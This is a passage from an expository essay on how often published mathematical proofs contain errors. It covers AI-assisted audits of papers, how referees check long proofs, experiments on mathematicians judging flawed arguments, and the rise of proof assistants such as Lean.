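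Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed, so his figure is a minimum for the papers he chose. He likes the method because the errors it reports are quick to confirm. If someone claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can check the claim in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

In *From Euler to Today* (2025), Igor Rivin reports a far larger audit, with less confirmation of the flagged errors. A system built with GPT-5 and Claude checked mathematics papers on arXiv. The share it flagged as containing an error ranged from 3.6 percent in geometric topology to 11.4 percent in dynamical systems and 13.6 percent in a small group of papers on history and general topics.

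These figures deserve little weight. Rivin puts the total at over 37,000 papers in one place and over 65,000 in another, while the counts for the separate fields add up to about 49,000. He gives the error rate for category theory as 6.1 percent in one place and 0 percent in another. The system also makes mistakes. It flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, and Rivin judged that in four of them both Euler and the model were wrong. The paper disputes one of Euler's claims with a series whose exponents are 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and says that the gaps between them are unbounded, but the gaps are always 1 or 2. Many papers on arXiv are preprints that no referee has seen, so even a perfect audit would not give the error rate for published proofs.

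A better-controlled study looked only at theorem statements. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 *Annals* papers into Lean, then had AI models compare each version with the original. In seven of the papers, the theorem as printed was false because an assumption was missing. Nearly all the omissions were trivial. One theorem needs a set to be nonempty, another needs a number T to be greater than 1, and a third fails for n = 2 but holds from n = 3 on. Experts would supply most of these conditions without noticing. The seven papers are 14 percent of the sample, which is close to Lamport's 13 percent for incorrect results only by coincidence, because Lamport excluded easily corrected mistakes like these.

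By October 2026, people using AI had produced computer-checked proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, with the missing assumptions added, so at least those 40 are true. However, the *Annals* is among the most selective journals, and the team started with theorems that were easy to state in Lean.

Outside mathematics, *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a similar checker for published papers about AI. It flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human experts confirmed 263 of them, or more than four per paper. Such rates depend heavily on what one counts as a mistake.

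In all these audits, the model may miss errors. To correct for this, researchers need to test it on papers with known errors and see how many it misses. Some researchers insert errors on purpose, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, objects that such errors can be unlike any that arise in practice. Others collect real errors from errata and retractions, but these may be easier to spot than undiscovered ones, since someone has already found them.

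| Source | Papers | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport | 84, mostly ring theory | Error in a proof or result, not easily corrected | 33% |
| Lamport | The same 84 | Incorrect result | 13% |
| Castillo-Ramirez | A few dozen, in his own areas | Mistake flagged by AI and confirmed by him | Roughly 10–17% |
| Browning and colleagues | 50 from the *Annals* | Main theorem false as printed, usually for a trivial reason | 14% |
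| Rivin | About 49,000 on arXiv | Error flagged by AI | 3.6–13.6%, by field |
| Hauptman and colleagues | 20 medical journals | Published erratum | 4.2 per 100 articles |
| Heyman and Maerten | Three psychology journals | Published correction | 1–3 per 100 articles |

### Why long proofs are more at risk

None of these figures accounts for length, and a longer proof has more places to go wrong. If each step of a proof is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then a proof of n steps is free of error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

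If an impressively careful author has a probability p = 0.1 percent of getting each step wrong, independently of the others, a proof of 100 steps is free of error with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. This falls to about 37 percent for 1,000 steps and about 0.0045 percent, or one proof in 22,000, for 10,000 steps. If a typical paper had 1,000 steps, Lamport's figure of a third of papers containing errors would correspond to about one wrong step in 2,500.

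The formula overestimates the chance of an error because steps are not independent. An author who misunderstands a definition is likely to make several wrong steps as a result. If wrong steps always came in groups of ten, with the same average of one per 1,000, a proof of 1,000 steps would have only about a one in ten chance of containing any error, instead of nearly two in three. A false intermediate result also often leads to something absurd a page later, and the author fixes it before anyone else sees the proof.

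Citations can spread errors from one paper to another. An author who cites a false theorem inherits the error without making a wrong step, as two authors in Bergman's first batch did. A proof that cites 50 earlier papers therefore depends on many more steps than it contains.

The formula also treats every wrong step as fatal, though most are not. In 17 of the 28 flawed papers in Lamport's count, Bergman reported no incorrect result. Gwern retells a story from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota that David Hilbert's collected papers turned out to be full of errors when the publishers prepared them for print. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting them without major changes to any theorem, except in one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. This is an anecdote about one of the best mathematicians of his time, who may have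 been better than most at recognizing true statements.

An error may also do no harm because nobody uses the result. The mathematics blogger Cook quotes Zeilberger's remark that most mathematical papers are "leaves in the web of knowledge", which nobody reads or uses to prove anything else. But nobody can tell in advance which papers will go unused. Agélas's claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis rested on the false identity that Brent refuted.

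## How do referees check a long proof?

Few researchers have studied refereeing in mathematics, and most of them did it by asking editors and referees to describe their work. The largest body of evidence is Greiffenhagen's, which consists of 95 interviews (49 in person and 46 by phone or video) and the 120 quick opinions, 100 referee reports and 50 emails that interviewees shared. One of the two papers based on this material covers how referees check correctness. The other, *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen 2023), covers what editors ask before anyone checks it. Most of the editors worked in North America or Europe, and they tended to work for strong journals. Of the 111 journals they discussed, 70 were in the top quarter of a standard ranking, so the findings describe strong journals better than others.

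Geist and colleagues ran a much smaller survey. In March 2009 they sent five questions to 27 editors, nine each from journals they judged to be top, middle and lower level, and 13 replied. Line Edslev Andersen, who studies how mathematicians work, interviewed seven mathematicians about their refereeing, and Greiffenhagen summarizes the results. None of these researchers watched a referee at work or compared a report with the errors in the paper, so their evidence is weak on how well refereeing works, though it is good on what referees do.

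### Importance first

Top journals used to send a submission straight to a referee, and an author might wait months or years to hear that a theorem was correct but not interesting enough. The number of submissions also grew faster than the number of experts. In the early 2000s these journals therefore began to ask for quick opinions before sending a paper to a referee.

In a standard request, one editor asks experts whether the results deserve publication "assuming that all the proofs are correct and clearly written". Another editor expects the expert to spend one to five minutes on the paper. The expert reads the introduction, skims the rest, and often answers by naming a journal of the right level for the paper. These requests are frequent, and one mathematician received three during a one-hour interview.

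When an editor asks a senior expert for a quick opinion, the expert, who may know the problem best, judges only the paper's importance, and the editor gives the detailed reading to someone younger. Some editors don't see this as a loss. One said that older referees skip the proof of a lemma if they can see how to prove it themselves, while younger ones write much more thorough reports.

Quick opinions also change what the referee has left to decide. At one group of journals, editors put the chance of acceptance after a good quick opinion at 80 to 90 percent, so the paper is accepted unless the referee finds something wrong. At another group, they put it below half. These are editors' impressions, since Greiffenhagen could not get statistics. A few interviewees worried that a quick look is not enough for very technical work, where the important part may be in the details.

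### One reader and about ten hours

One person usually does the technical reading. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they spend an average of eight to ten hours on a paper, though one called 50 hours "not unusual" and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Reported times in other disciplines range from two to six hours. The editors who answered Geist and colleagues expected referees to spend 5 to 80 hours on correctness alone, and many refused to give a number because the time depends so much on the paper. The editors allowed about 14 weeks for a report on a 20-page paper.

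If refereeing takes ten hours for 20 pages, or half an hour a page, a 200-page proof would take 100 hours, and Almgren's 1,728 pages would take 864, which is more than 21 weeks of full-time work. Even a year seemed optimistic to Hales, so long proofs probably take longer per page. One referee spent several months on 53 dense pages and reported that even the statement of the main result took two pages to write out in detail.

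Long proofs also take more work to revise and recheck. An author who fills one gap often has to change other parts of the paper, which the referee must then reread. After two or three rounds, referees lose patience. One editor described a three-strikes rule, under which the journal gives up on a paper if the referee still can't tell whether the result is true. The journal can thus reject a correct proof, or an author can submit a wrong one elsewhere, without anyone having determined whether the proof is correct.

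Referees get little in return, since they are anonymous to the author and reports don't go on a CV. They do get an early, close look at methods they may want to use, and at a top journal they know that the leading experts on the editorial board will read their reports. Referees therefore put more effort into important papers, and editors easily find referees for really good ones. One interviewee thought lower-ranked journals sometimes get better reports because they ask people who receive fewer requests.

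Geist and colleagues asked journal editors what percentage of referees do a good job of checking correctness, and the average answer was 52.3 percent. The average was 61.3 percent among editors of top journals and 42.5 percent among editors of middle-level journals, but only four editors replied from each group, and editors see a referee's report but not how carefully the referee read the paper. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson is more pessimistic. In a passage that Frans and Kosolosky quote, he says that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed, because somebody reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems all right.

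Journals don't ask for much more than this. An American Mathematical Society manual from 2015 says the referee should be "reasonably convinced" of the paper's accuracy. Of the eleven editors who told Geist and colleagues how much a referee should check, six said every proof and five said some of them, though one of the six admitted being happy with a referee who checks only some. The reports vary accordingly. Some referees certify that everything is correct, some write "The proof is correct I think", and some say that they did not check every detail. An editor who has already kept the author waiting for months may not want to start again with a new referee, and one told Greiffenhagen that he usually publishes such papers "grudgingly". The journal's readers don't see the reports, so they can't tell whether a referee worked through a paper for six weeks or skimmed it.

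### Would a second referee help?

Andersen concluded from her interviews that one referee is enough to judge whether a proof is valid, given how mathematicians work. The rate at which referees agree provides some indirect support for this. Most mathematics journals have only one report per paper, so Geist and colleagues used data from conferences, where several referees score each submission. One was a mathematics conference and seven were in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The mathematics conference scored 0.78 and the other seven between 0.20 and 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13.

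However, the comparison is weak evidence about errors. A score combines correctness with importance, and conference referees may admit that they had no time to check the details. Two referees can agree about a paper even if both skipped the page that contains a mistake.

According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on its result, because people with different backgrounds check in different ways. If each referee misses a particular error half the time, three independent referees will all miss it one time in eight. But referees are not independent if they all focus on the same difficult step and accept the same easy ones without checking them closely.

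### Looking for the hard step

Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees began by saying that they don't read line by line. They first look for the structure of the argument. One described dividing the steps into those that looked doable by known techniques and those where he had "no idea" how he would do them himself. He spent a long time on the second kind and never checked some of the first.

An expert in the area often knows where the trouble will be. One interviewee opens a 70-page paper on a well-known question at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Andersen's interviewees compared a result with what they already knew and checked in detail only what looked surprising or suspicious. A result may be too strong for the methods behind it, or a small lemma may not fit with other papers. One interviewee gets suspicious when the writing suddenly becomes careless,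 and then wants to check every word.

This is a sensible way to spend ten hours, and Zariski caught Derwidué's mistakes in much the same way, because he knew where the difficulty lay. But it can miss errors in steps that look easy. One interviewee had recently refereed a paper of about 34 pages, which he considered very long for mathematics. He found the first part excellent and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible". This kind of reading would have missed the errors in both Kempe's last case and Baker's claim about regions.

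A referee can catch some plausible but false steps by testing them on examples, as Zariski and Brent did. However, examples would probably not have exposed Kempe's error or Baker's.

### Trusting authors and citations

Referees also save time by trusting some authors more than others. Editors told Greiffenhagen that a mathematician with a long record of sound papers gets a lighter check than somebody who has just finished a PhD, and one said that the process would break down if every paper got the same scrutiny. But referees look harder when an expert writes outside their own area, and someone giving a quick opinion may warn the editor that an author has had "correctness issues in the past".

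Geist and colleagues quote a mathematician who described how a referee handles a 50-page paper by somebody famous. The referee can't quite confirm a step, wonders whether he just doesn't know enough, and has other things to do. He ends up believing the proof because "he's publishing it, not I". Phragmén had the same thought about Poincaré, but he kept asking questions.

Reputation may not have been the only reason *Econometrica* accepted the paper on the Arrow–Debreu theorem, a central result of mathematical economics, in the 1950s. An associate editor had chosen the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check the argument thoroughly, and Phipps strongly objected to publication. The editors accepted the paper anyway. They had one other report, a few lines long with four typographical corrections, and detailed comments from the associate editor, who had decided against thoroughly checking the mathematics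 himself. Economists accepted the theorem very quickly.

Hiding the author's name would remove this shortcut. When the American Mathematical Society tried it in the 1970s, some mathematicians objected that refereeing would become impossible. The society introduced the practice at two of its journals in 2022. Many editors doubt that it can work, because most papers are already on a preprint server under the author's name.

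Cited theorems get even less scrutiny than proofs by famous authors. Some editors refuse a paper that depends on results no journal has yet accepted, which implies that they regard accepted results as settled. But a true theorem can still be cited where it doesn't apply. Frans and Kosolosky, drawing on Philip Davis, argue that an author who cites a theorem leaves the reader to verify that all its conditions hold in the new setting. To do this for every citation, a referee would have to look up each theorem in its most modern form and compare the conditions one by one, which in a long proof could take longer than reading the proof itself.

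### How referees found the gap in Wiles's proof

Wiles's proof was refereed very differently. Wiles announced it at a conference in Cambridge in June 1993 and submitted a 200-page manuscript to *Inventiones Mathematicae*. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), the editor divided the manuscript among six referees. If the shares were equal, each referee had about 33 pages, roughly the length of the paper whose second half Greiffenhagen's interviewee took on trust.

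The proof starts from an imagined solution aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. That solution would define an elliptic curve, a type of curve given by a cubic equation, in this case y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ). Ken Ribet had shown that this curve could not be modular, meaning it could not correspond to a modular form, a kind of function with many symmetries. So if Wiles could prove that every elliptic curve in a certain class, including this one, was modular, the imagined solution could not exist.

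Wiles did this by counting. In NOVA's *The Proof* (1997) he explains that nobody had found a way to count elliptic curves and modular forms directly, so he replaced the curves with related algebraic objects called Galois representations and compared the number of those with the number of modular forms. Every suitable modular form gives a Galois representation, so he needed to show that there were no others. For that he needed a precise upper limit on the size of a Selmer group. He planned to get it from an Euler system, a linked family of algebraic objects that can limit the size of such a group.

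Nick Katz refereed the section containing this step, and he and a French colleague, Luc Illusie, spent two months checking its logic line by line. Whenever they couldn't follow something, Katz emailed Wiles for an explanation. Wiles's answers satisfied them until late August, when one did not. Wiles then looked more closely and found that he had not properly constructed the Euler system.

The referees found a gap in Wiles's proof rather than a false statement, and they did not assume that it could be filled. Katz had not questioned the same step when he attended Wiles's lectures, but as a referee he had to tell Wiles in writing whether he understood it.

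Finding out whether the gap could be filled took another year, and the referees could not do that part. Very few people knew about the problem until December 1993, when Wiles announced that the calculation was not yet complete. Through the spring and most of the summer of 1994, he and Richard Taylor tried small corrections to the Euler system argument and then other approaches. In September, close to giving up, Wiles looked at the method one last time to see exactly why it had failed. He realized that it gave him what he needed to rescue an Iwasawa theory approach he had abandoned three years earlier. That approach would work if certain algebras built from modular forms, called Hecke algebras, had a particular structure, and Taylor and Wiles proved together that they do. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the two papers in May 1995.

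Faltings (1995) writes in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that Taylor and Wiles's joint paper "does not close this gap but circumvents it", meaning that nobody has ever completed the proof Wiles first submitted. A referee who trusted Wiles's excellent record would have been right that the theorem is true, even though the manuscript was wrong.

Few papers could be refereed as closely as Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor found six referees because it was the most famous problem in mathematics. Two of them, if Illusie counts as a referee, spent about two months on a single section, and Wiles answered questions almost daily. For an ordinary 200-page proof, an editor has trouble finding even one referee.

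### Does later use make up for what referees miss?

Most mathematicians know that refereeing is this uneven, and they rely on the literature anyway. They usually defend this by saying that refereeing is only the first check, which makes relying on a single referee less worrying. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that it "adds a bit of certainty", and that the rest comes from other mathematicians who use the result and find nothing wrong. Andersen (2021), in *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof*, likewise says that the community accepts a proof only once several experts have checked it.

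Some mathematics prizes require a waiting period after a proof is published. The Clay Mathematics Institute pays for a solution to a Millennium Problem only if at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the solution. The prize that Paul Wolfskehl left in 1906 for Fermat's Last Theorem also had a two-year wait.

A two-year wait would not have caught the best-known errors, which lasted between eight and 46 years. These cases are a biased sample, so we can't infer from them how many errors a two-year wait would catch, but they show that a false theorem can be widely used for decades.

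This seems to be because most use doesn't test the proof. A mathematician who cites a theorem relies on the statement alone, and will notice a problem only if it leads to something absurd. Someone who borrows the method has to read the argument, but Greiffenhagen cites work by Barany and MacKenzie, who found that researchers look for key passages with ideas they can use and do not read from start to end. They are therefore likely to skip the same routine-looking steps that the referee skipped. Baker's successors copied his faulty step, though reuse did expose the gap in the quantum Stein's lemma.

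A stronger part of the defense is the philosopher Jody Azzouni's argument, which Frans and Kosolosky quote, that once someone exposes an error, mathematicians give up everything they built on it, however long they have believed it. That is broadly what happened with Baker's theorem. Frans and Kosolosky still call the overall argument too naive because it assumes that people check proofs, and they think proofs are not checked enough at any stage.

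A more modest defense is that later use supports the theorem even when the published proof is bad. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, calls a proof fixable if other experts can correct any mistakes in it. Wiles's manuscript was fixable only in a loose sense, since correcting it took Wiles himself and a collaborator a year. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, discusses flawed proofs whose overall plan survived correction and accepted proofs that turned out to be fundamentally wrong. So an expert's feeling that a result must be right is probably some evidence for it, but it did not help with Roos's theorem, which was false as stated.

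All of these defenses also need people who can read the proof. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers with a + b = c. Many mathematicians could not follow it because he had built it on his own concepts, which almost nobody else knew. It was published in 2021 in a journal of which he was chief editor. Two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, wrote notes arguing that it is not a proof. When Greiffenhagen described the case, some mathematicians believed the published proof, others thought it was flawed, and many were undecided.

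## When experts read a proof closely, how well do they find its flaws?

Researchers in mathematics education have tested how well experts spot errors, which interviews with referees cannot measure. They give mathematicians short arguments, some of them flawed, and ask whether each is a valid proof.

A referee has to notice that something is wrong, find the step where it goes wrong, and judge whether the flaw matters. In the experiments where mathematicians read clearly wrong arguments, none accepted one. But mathematicians often disagreed about whether a gap mattered, and the experiments provide little information about how well they find the exact step where a proof goes wrong.

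### An error planted among real proofs

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave eight number theory arguments to eight mathematicians at a regional university in the southern United States and watched as they thought aloud. All of them did research and had refereed papers, but none specialized in number theory.

Four of the arguments were attempts to prove that n is divisible by 3 if n² is, and Weber said that students had written them. He presented the other four as arguments that a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. Two of these came from the *American Mathematical Monthly*, a colleague supplied one, and Weber wrote one himself with an error in it.

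Weber's argument is a flawed proof of a true theorem, that there are infinitely many primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Suppose there are only finitely many. Their product plus 4 also leaves remainder 1, and none of them divides it. The argument then reaches a contradiction by using the false statement that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. For example, 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor is 3.

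All eight mathematicians rejected this argument, even though Weber had presented it as a colleague's work. They also rejected the two student arguments that contained clear errors. In one of these, the student assumes in the second line that n = 3m, which is what the student has to prove, and one mathematician stopped reading there.

The eight readers had more trouble with a published 20-line proof about odd perfect numbers. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does.) Four accepted it, three could not decide, and one called it "probably valid" but wanted more time. Nobody spent more than 20 minutes on any argument, and only two readers got through all of them.

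Weber also counted 225 times when a reader came to a claim that needed checking. Readers accepted 122 of these claims immediately, without comment. They rejected 20 and could not decide about six. In the other 77 cases they hesitated and then found a reason to accept the claim, but only 15 of these reasons were proofs of the step. Another 33 were informal arguments, 19 rested on examples, and ten fitted no category.

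One of Weber's readers had to check that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. He worked out that 3² + 1 = 10, which leaves remainder 2, and moved on. The claim is true, and Weber's readers seemed to choose their examples with some understanding of the subject. But checking small examples would not have exposed Grunwald's false theorem, which is correct for squares, cubes and fourth powers and fails for eighth powers.

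### Where readers split

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock showed six arguments to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University. Five of the arguments were Weber's, including the one with the planted error, and the sixth was from calculus. Each person read the arguments alone, on a screen that tracked their eye movements, and judged each one "valid" or "invalid".

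| Argument | What is wrong with it | Accepted by Weber's 8 mathematicians | Accepted by Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians | Accepted by their 18 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² and 3, separate odd and even cases | Wrong algebra and logic | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| n² and 3, starting from n = 3m | Assumes the conclusion | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Primes with remainder 1 | False claim about prime factors | 0 | 0 | 8 |
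| n² and 3, in five lines | Gives no reason for one step | 2 (1 undecided) | 5 | 4 |
| n² and 3, by contradiction | Awkward wording only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Integral of 1/x | Unstated assumptions | Not used | 6 | 11 |

Across both studies, 20 mathematicians each judged the three clearly flawed arguments, and all 60 verdicts were "invalid". The students accepted these arguments in 28 of 54 cases, about the rate expected from guessing. The mathematicians' result covers only three flaws, and for any one of them, 20 catches out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14 percent.

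On the other three arguments, Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians gave 18 "valid" verdicts and 18 "invalid" ones. The five-line argument below, with its symbols put into words, shows why the verdicts were split.

1. Let n be an integer with n² = 3x, for an integer x.
2. Then 3 divides n².
3. Because n² = 3x, we have n · n = 3x.
4. So 3 divides n.
5. Hence n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is.

The flaw is that line 4 does not follow from line 3 by algebra alone. Replacing the number 3 with 4 throughout would make the same five lines "prove" something false, since 4 divides 2² but not 2. Line 4 is true because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors.

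All eight of Weber's mathematicians saw this, but they disagreed about whether the student could leave the reason out. One judged the proof invalid, arguing that the exercise would be silly if the students already knew the fact about primes, so the student needed to justify the step. Another thought the proof was correct, though perhaps not for a beginner. A third refused to give a verdict without knowing what the course had covered.

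Six of the 20 mathematicians rejected the proof by contradiction, even though it is correct. Their recorded objections were about presentation. One reader said the author had most of the ingredients but had not put them in the right order. So an "invalid" verdict does not always mean the reader has found an error.

The calculus argument tries to prove that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. The usual formula for the integral of xᵏ, xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) plus a constant, divides by zero at k = −1. The argument chooses the constant so that the formula becomes (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), then lets k approach −1. This expression does approach ln x; for example, at x = 2 and k = −0.99 it is 0.696, and ln 2 is 0.693.

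One mathematician pointed out that textbooks usually define the logarithm as this integral, so it was unclear what the author was taking as known. Another thought the argument was probably valid, but with many assumptions "hidden under the hood". The proof also gives no reason why the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, though this is true here. An expert could fill all of these gaps, and half of the experts let them pass.

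### Different standards or missed problems?

Inglis and Alcock saw two possible explanations for such splits. Some readers may have missed a problem that others noticed, in which case they should change their minds once somebody points it out. Or mathematicians may have different standards for what a proof can leave out.

In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians judged one argument from undergraduate calculus, and again they disagreed substantially. Most of those who called it valid kept their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, so the verdict on a paper may depend partly on which kind of mathematician the editor asks.

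This supports the idea that standards differ, although people also tend to defend a verdict they have already given. Readers who had rejected the argument were more confident than those who had accepted it.

Disagreement also depends on which arguments the researchers choose, and Inglis and Alcock described three of theirs as contestable. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. Many research papers contain only standard kinds of reasoning, so referees may disagree less often than the calculus studies suggest.

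These results don't measure how well experts find the wrong step. Inglis and Alcock's readers only had to choose a verdict, so someone who chose "invalid" for a bad reason counted the same as someone who had found the false line. This matters much more in a long paper than in a four-line argument, where there are few places to look. Katz could tell Wiles which step he didn't understand, but Wiles himself worked out what was wrong with it.

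### What readers do and what they say they do

In the eye-tracking data, mathematicians and students took about the same time to read, but the mathematicians spent 45 percent of it on formulas and the students 55 percent. The mathematicians' eyes also moved between lines more often, about 79 times per argument compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra moves were between neighboring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason that connects one line to the next.

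Mathematicians' accounts of how they read matched these data less well. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), Weber and Mejia-Ramos used interviews to describe two ways of reading, "zooming in" on each line and "zooming out" to see how the main parts of the argument fit together. Several of Weber's earlier participants had also said they get the big picture first. But on average, Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians had used half of their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One said afterward that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she had not done so with this proof.

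Critics replied that nobody needs to skim a proof of a few lines. So Inglis and Alcock (*Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, 2018) tracked experts reading whole research papers and the proofs in them, and again found no evidence of skimming. Yet in a 2014 survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 92 percent of the mathematicians surveyed agreed that it is "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it closely. Large majorities also said they skim when refereeing.

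This mismatch is a reason for caution about referees' own accounts of their work. A referee who says he goes straight to the hard step may be describing how he thinks about the paper rather than the order in which he reads it. Eye movements can't settle that, because they don't show what a reader is thinking. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) found almost no difference in eye movements between people told to check a proof and people told to understand it.

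### Why agreement between referees says little about errors

The London Mathematical Society told a British parliamentary inquiry that experts can determine whether an argument is correct, and that "there is no room for disagreement". If so, one might expect mathematical referees to agree more than referees in other fields do. Geist and colleagues did find higher agreement at one mathematics conference, where Cohen's kappa was 0.78.

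One of those colleagues, Benedikt Löwe, later argued that such figures can't show how well referees detect errors. The model in *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers*, by Löwe (2022), has three quantities. A share e of submissions is fatally flawed, a referee detects a fatal flaw with probability m, and a referee who has detected nothing recommends acceptance with probability p. With two referees working independently, kappa is

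κ = m²pe(1 − e) / [(1 − em)(1 − p + pem)].

Kappa is a good guide to m if referees accept every paper in which they find no flaw (p = 1). But referees also reject sound papers because they find them unimportant. Suppose one paper in five is flawed, and each referee detects every flaw but independently accepts only half of the sound papers. Two referees then agree on only half of the sound papers, and kappa is 0.17. Löwe's experience as an editor suggests that p is 0.5 or lower in practice.

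High agreement is equally hard to interpret, because referees may share the same taste. If Löwe's two referees agree about a paper's importance 90 percent of the time, kappa is 0.77 whether they detect a tenth of the flawed papers or four-fifths of them. The kappa of 0.78 therefore doesn't show whether referees check very well or hardly at all.

Löwe adds that kappa can't distinguish referees who are unable to find an error from referees who could find it but don't spend the time. The experiments suggest that for obvious errors, not spending the time is the bigger problem.

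### Would a longer proof hide its flaws better?

These experiments were in some ways easier than refereeing. Readers knew that some of the arguments might be wrong, and half of those in Inglis and Alcock's study were. Referees seldom find an error that ruins a paper, so they have less reason to expect one. The experiments were also harder in some ways, because readers had minutes instead of weeks, could not question the author, and had nothing at stake beyond an £8 payment in the Loughborough study.

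The most important difference is length. Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians spent roughly 13 minutes on about 40 lines, or 20 seconds a line. At that speed, a 34-page paper with 40 lines a page would take about seven and a half hours, close to what referees report spending. But research proofs are much harder to read than school algebra. Weber's readers spent at most a minute a line on the proof about perfect numbers, and half of them still reached no firm verdict. At a minute a line, the 34-page paper would take almost 23 hours and a 200-page proof more than 130.

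The distance between conflicting steps also matters. In each flawed argument, the error is in one line or two neighboring lines, and the mathematicians mostly looked back and forth between neighboring lines. But Kempe's two color swaps were each valid alone and failed only in combination. In a long proof, two such steps may be many pages apart.

On the other hand, a long proof gives the reader more chances to notice an error, because a false lemma may lead to an absurd result later. Real referees also work closer to their own specialty than Weber's readers did. One of Weber's readers, an analyst, said that in his own field he has "a big bag of examples and counterexamples" and trusts his intuition, while in number theory he has to check every step. Another, who works in algebraic combinatorics, said he would read carefully in his own field but would probably just believe a published proof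 in an unfamiliar one. A long proof that combines several fields is likely to include material unfamiliar to any single referee.

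## Why did mathematicians turn to proof assistants?

A proof assistant applies the same rules to every line of a proof, while a referee knows some fields better than others and reads some pages more closely. But somebody must first write out the whole proof in the software's language, including the steps that a paper leaves to the reader, and for decades most mathematicians thought this was too much work. Several of those who wanted it done had proofs of their own that other people had read without settling whether they were correct.

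### How a proof assistant checks a proof

The proof that if a divides both b and c, then a divides b + c takes two lines in Lean:

```
theorem dvd_sum (a b c : Nat) : a ∣ b → a ∣ c → a ∣ b + c :=
  fun ⟨q, hq⟩ ⟨r, hr⟩ => ⟨q + r, by rw [hq, hr, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement. `Nat` means the whole numbers from 0 up, the vertical bar means "divides", and each arrow means "if ... then".

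The second line is the proof. In Lean, "a divides b" means that some whole number q satisfies b = a × q, so a proof of it consists of q together with a proof, here named `hq`, that b = a × q. The line takes such a pair for b and another, with the number r, for c, and builds the pair for b + c, whose number is q + r. The commands after `by` prove that b + c = a × (q + r). They replace b with a × q and c with a × r, then expand a × (q + r) using a library theorem named `Nat.mul_add`.

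Lean runs the script to produce a proof with every step spelled out, then passes that proof to the kernel. The kernel checks that q + r is a whole number, which the informal proof left to the reader. It also checks that `Nat.mul_add` applies to these numbers, that each replacement swaps one quantity for an equal one, and that the finished proof proves exactly what the first line states. If the author types q × r instead of q + r, Lean rejects the proof.

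The kernel is a small part of the software, and faults elsewhere cannot make it accept a false step. If a bug in the rewriting command or a bad guess by a person or an AI produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

Mathematicians who formalize research theorems in Lean build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked. Citing a theorem from Mathlib is safer than citing one from a journal, because Lean requires a proof that the theorem's conditions hold each time someone uses the theorem.

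In Lean, an author can also write the word `sorry` where a proof is missing. The software then flags every theorem that depends on it, whereas gaps in a published paper are unmarked. A team can therefore write out the statements first and fill in the proofs later, in any order.

### Voevodsky's two mistakes

The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn created the first proof assistant, Automath, in 1968, but few other mathematicians took an interest. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, became the best-known exception after he found a mistake in his own work. He described this in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study.

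Voevodsky worked on motivic cohomology, which assigns algebraic invariants to the shapes that polynomial equations define. Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the first lemma of Spencer Bloch's important 1986 paper in the field. The repair replaced one paragraph with thirty pages and was not made public until 1993. Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander avoided Bloch's lemma by relying on a paper that Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93.

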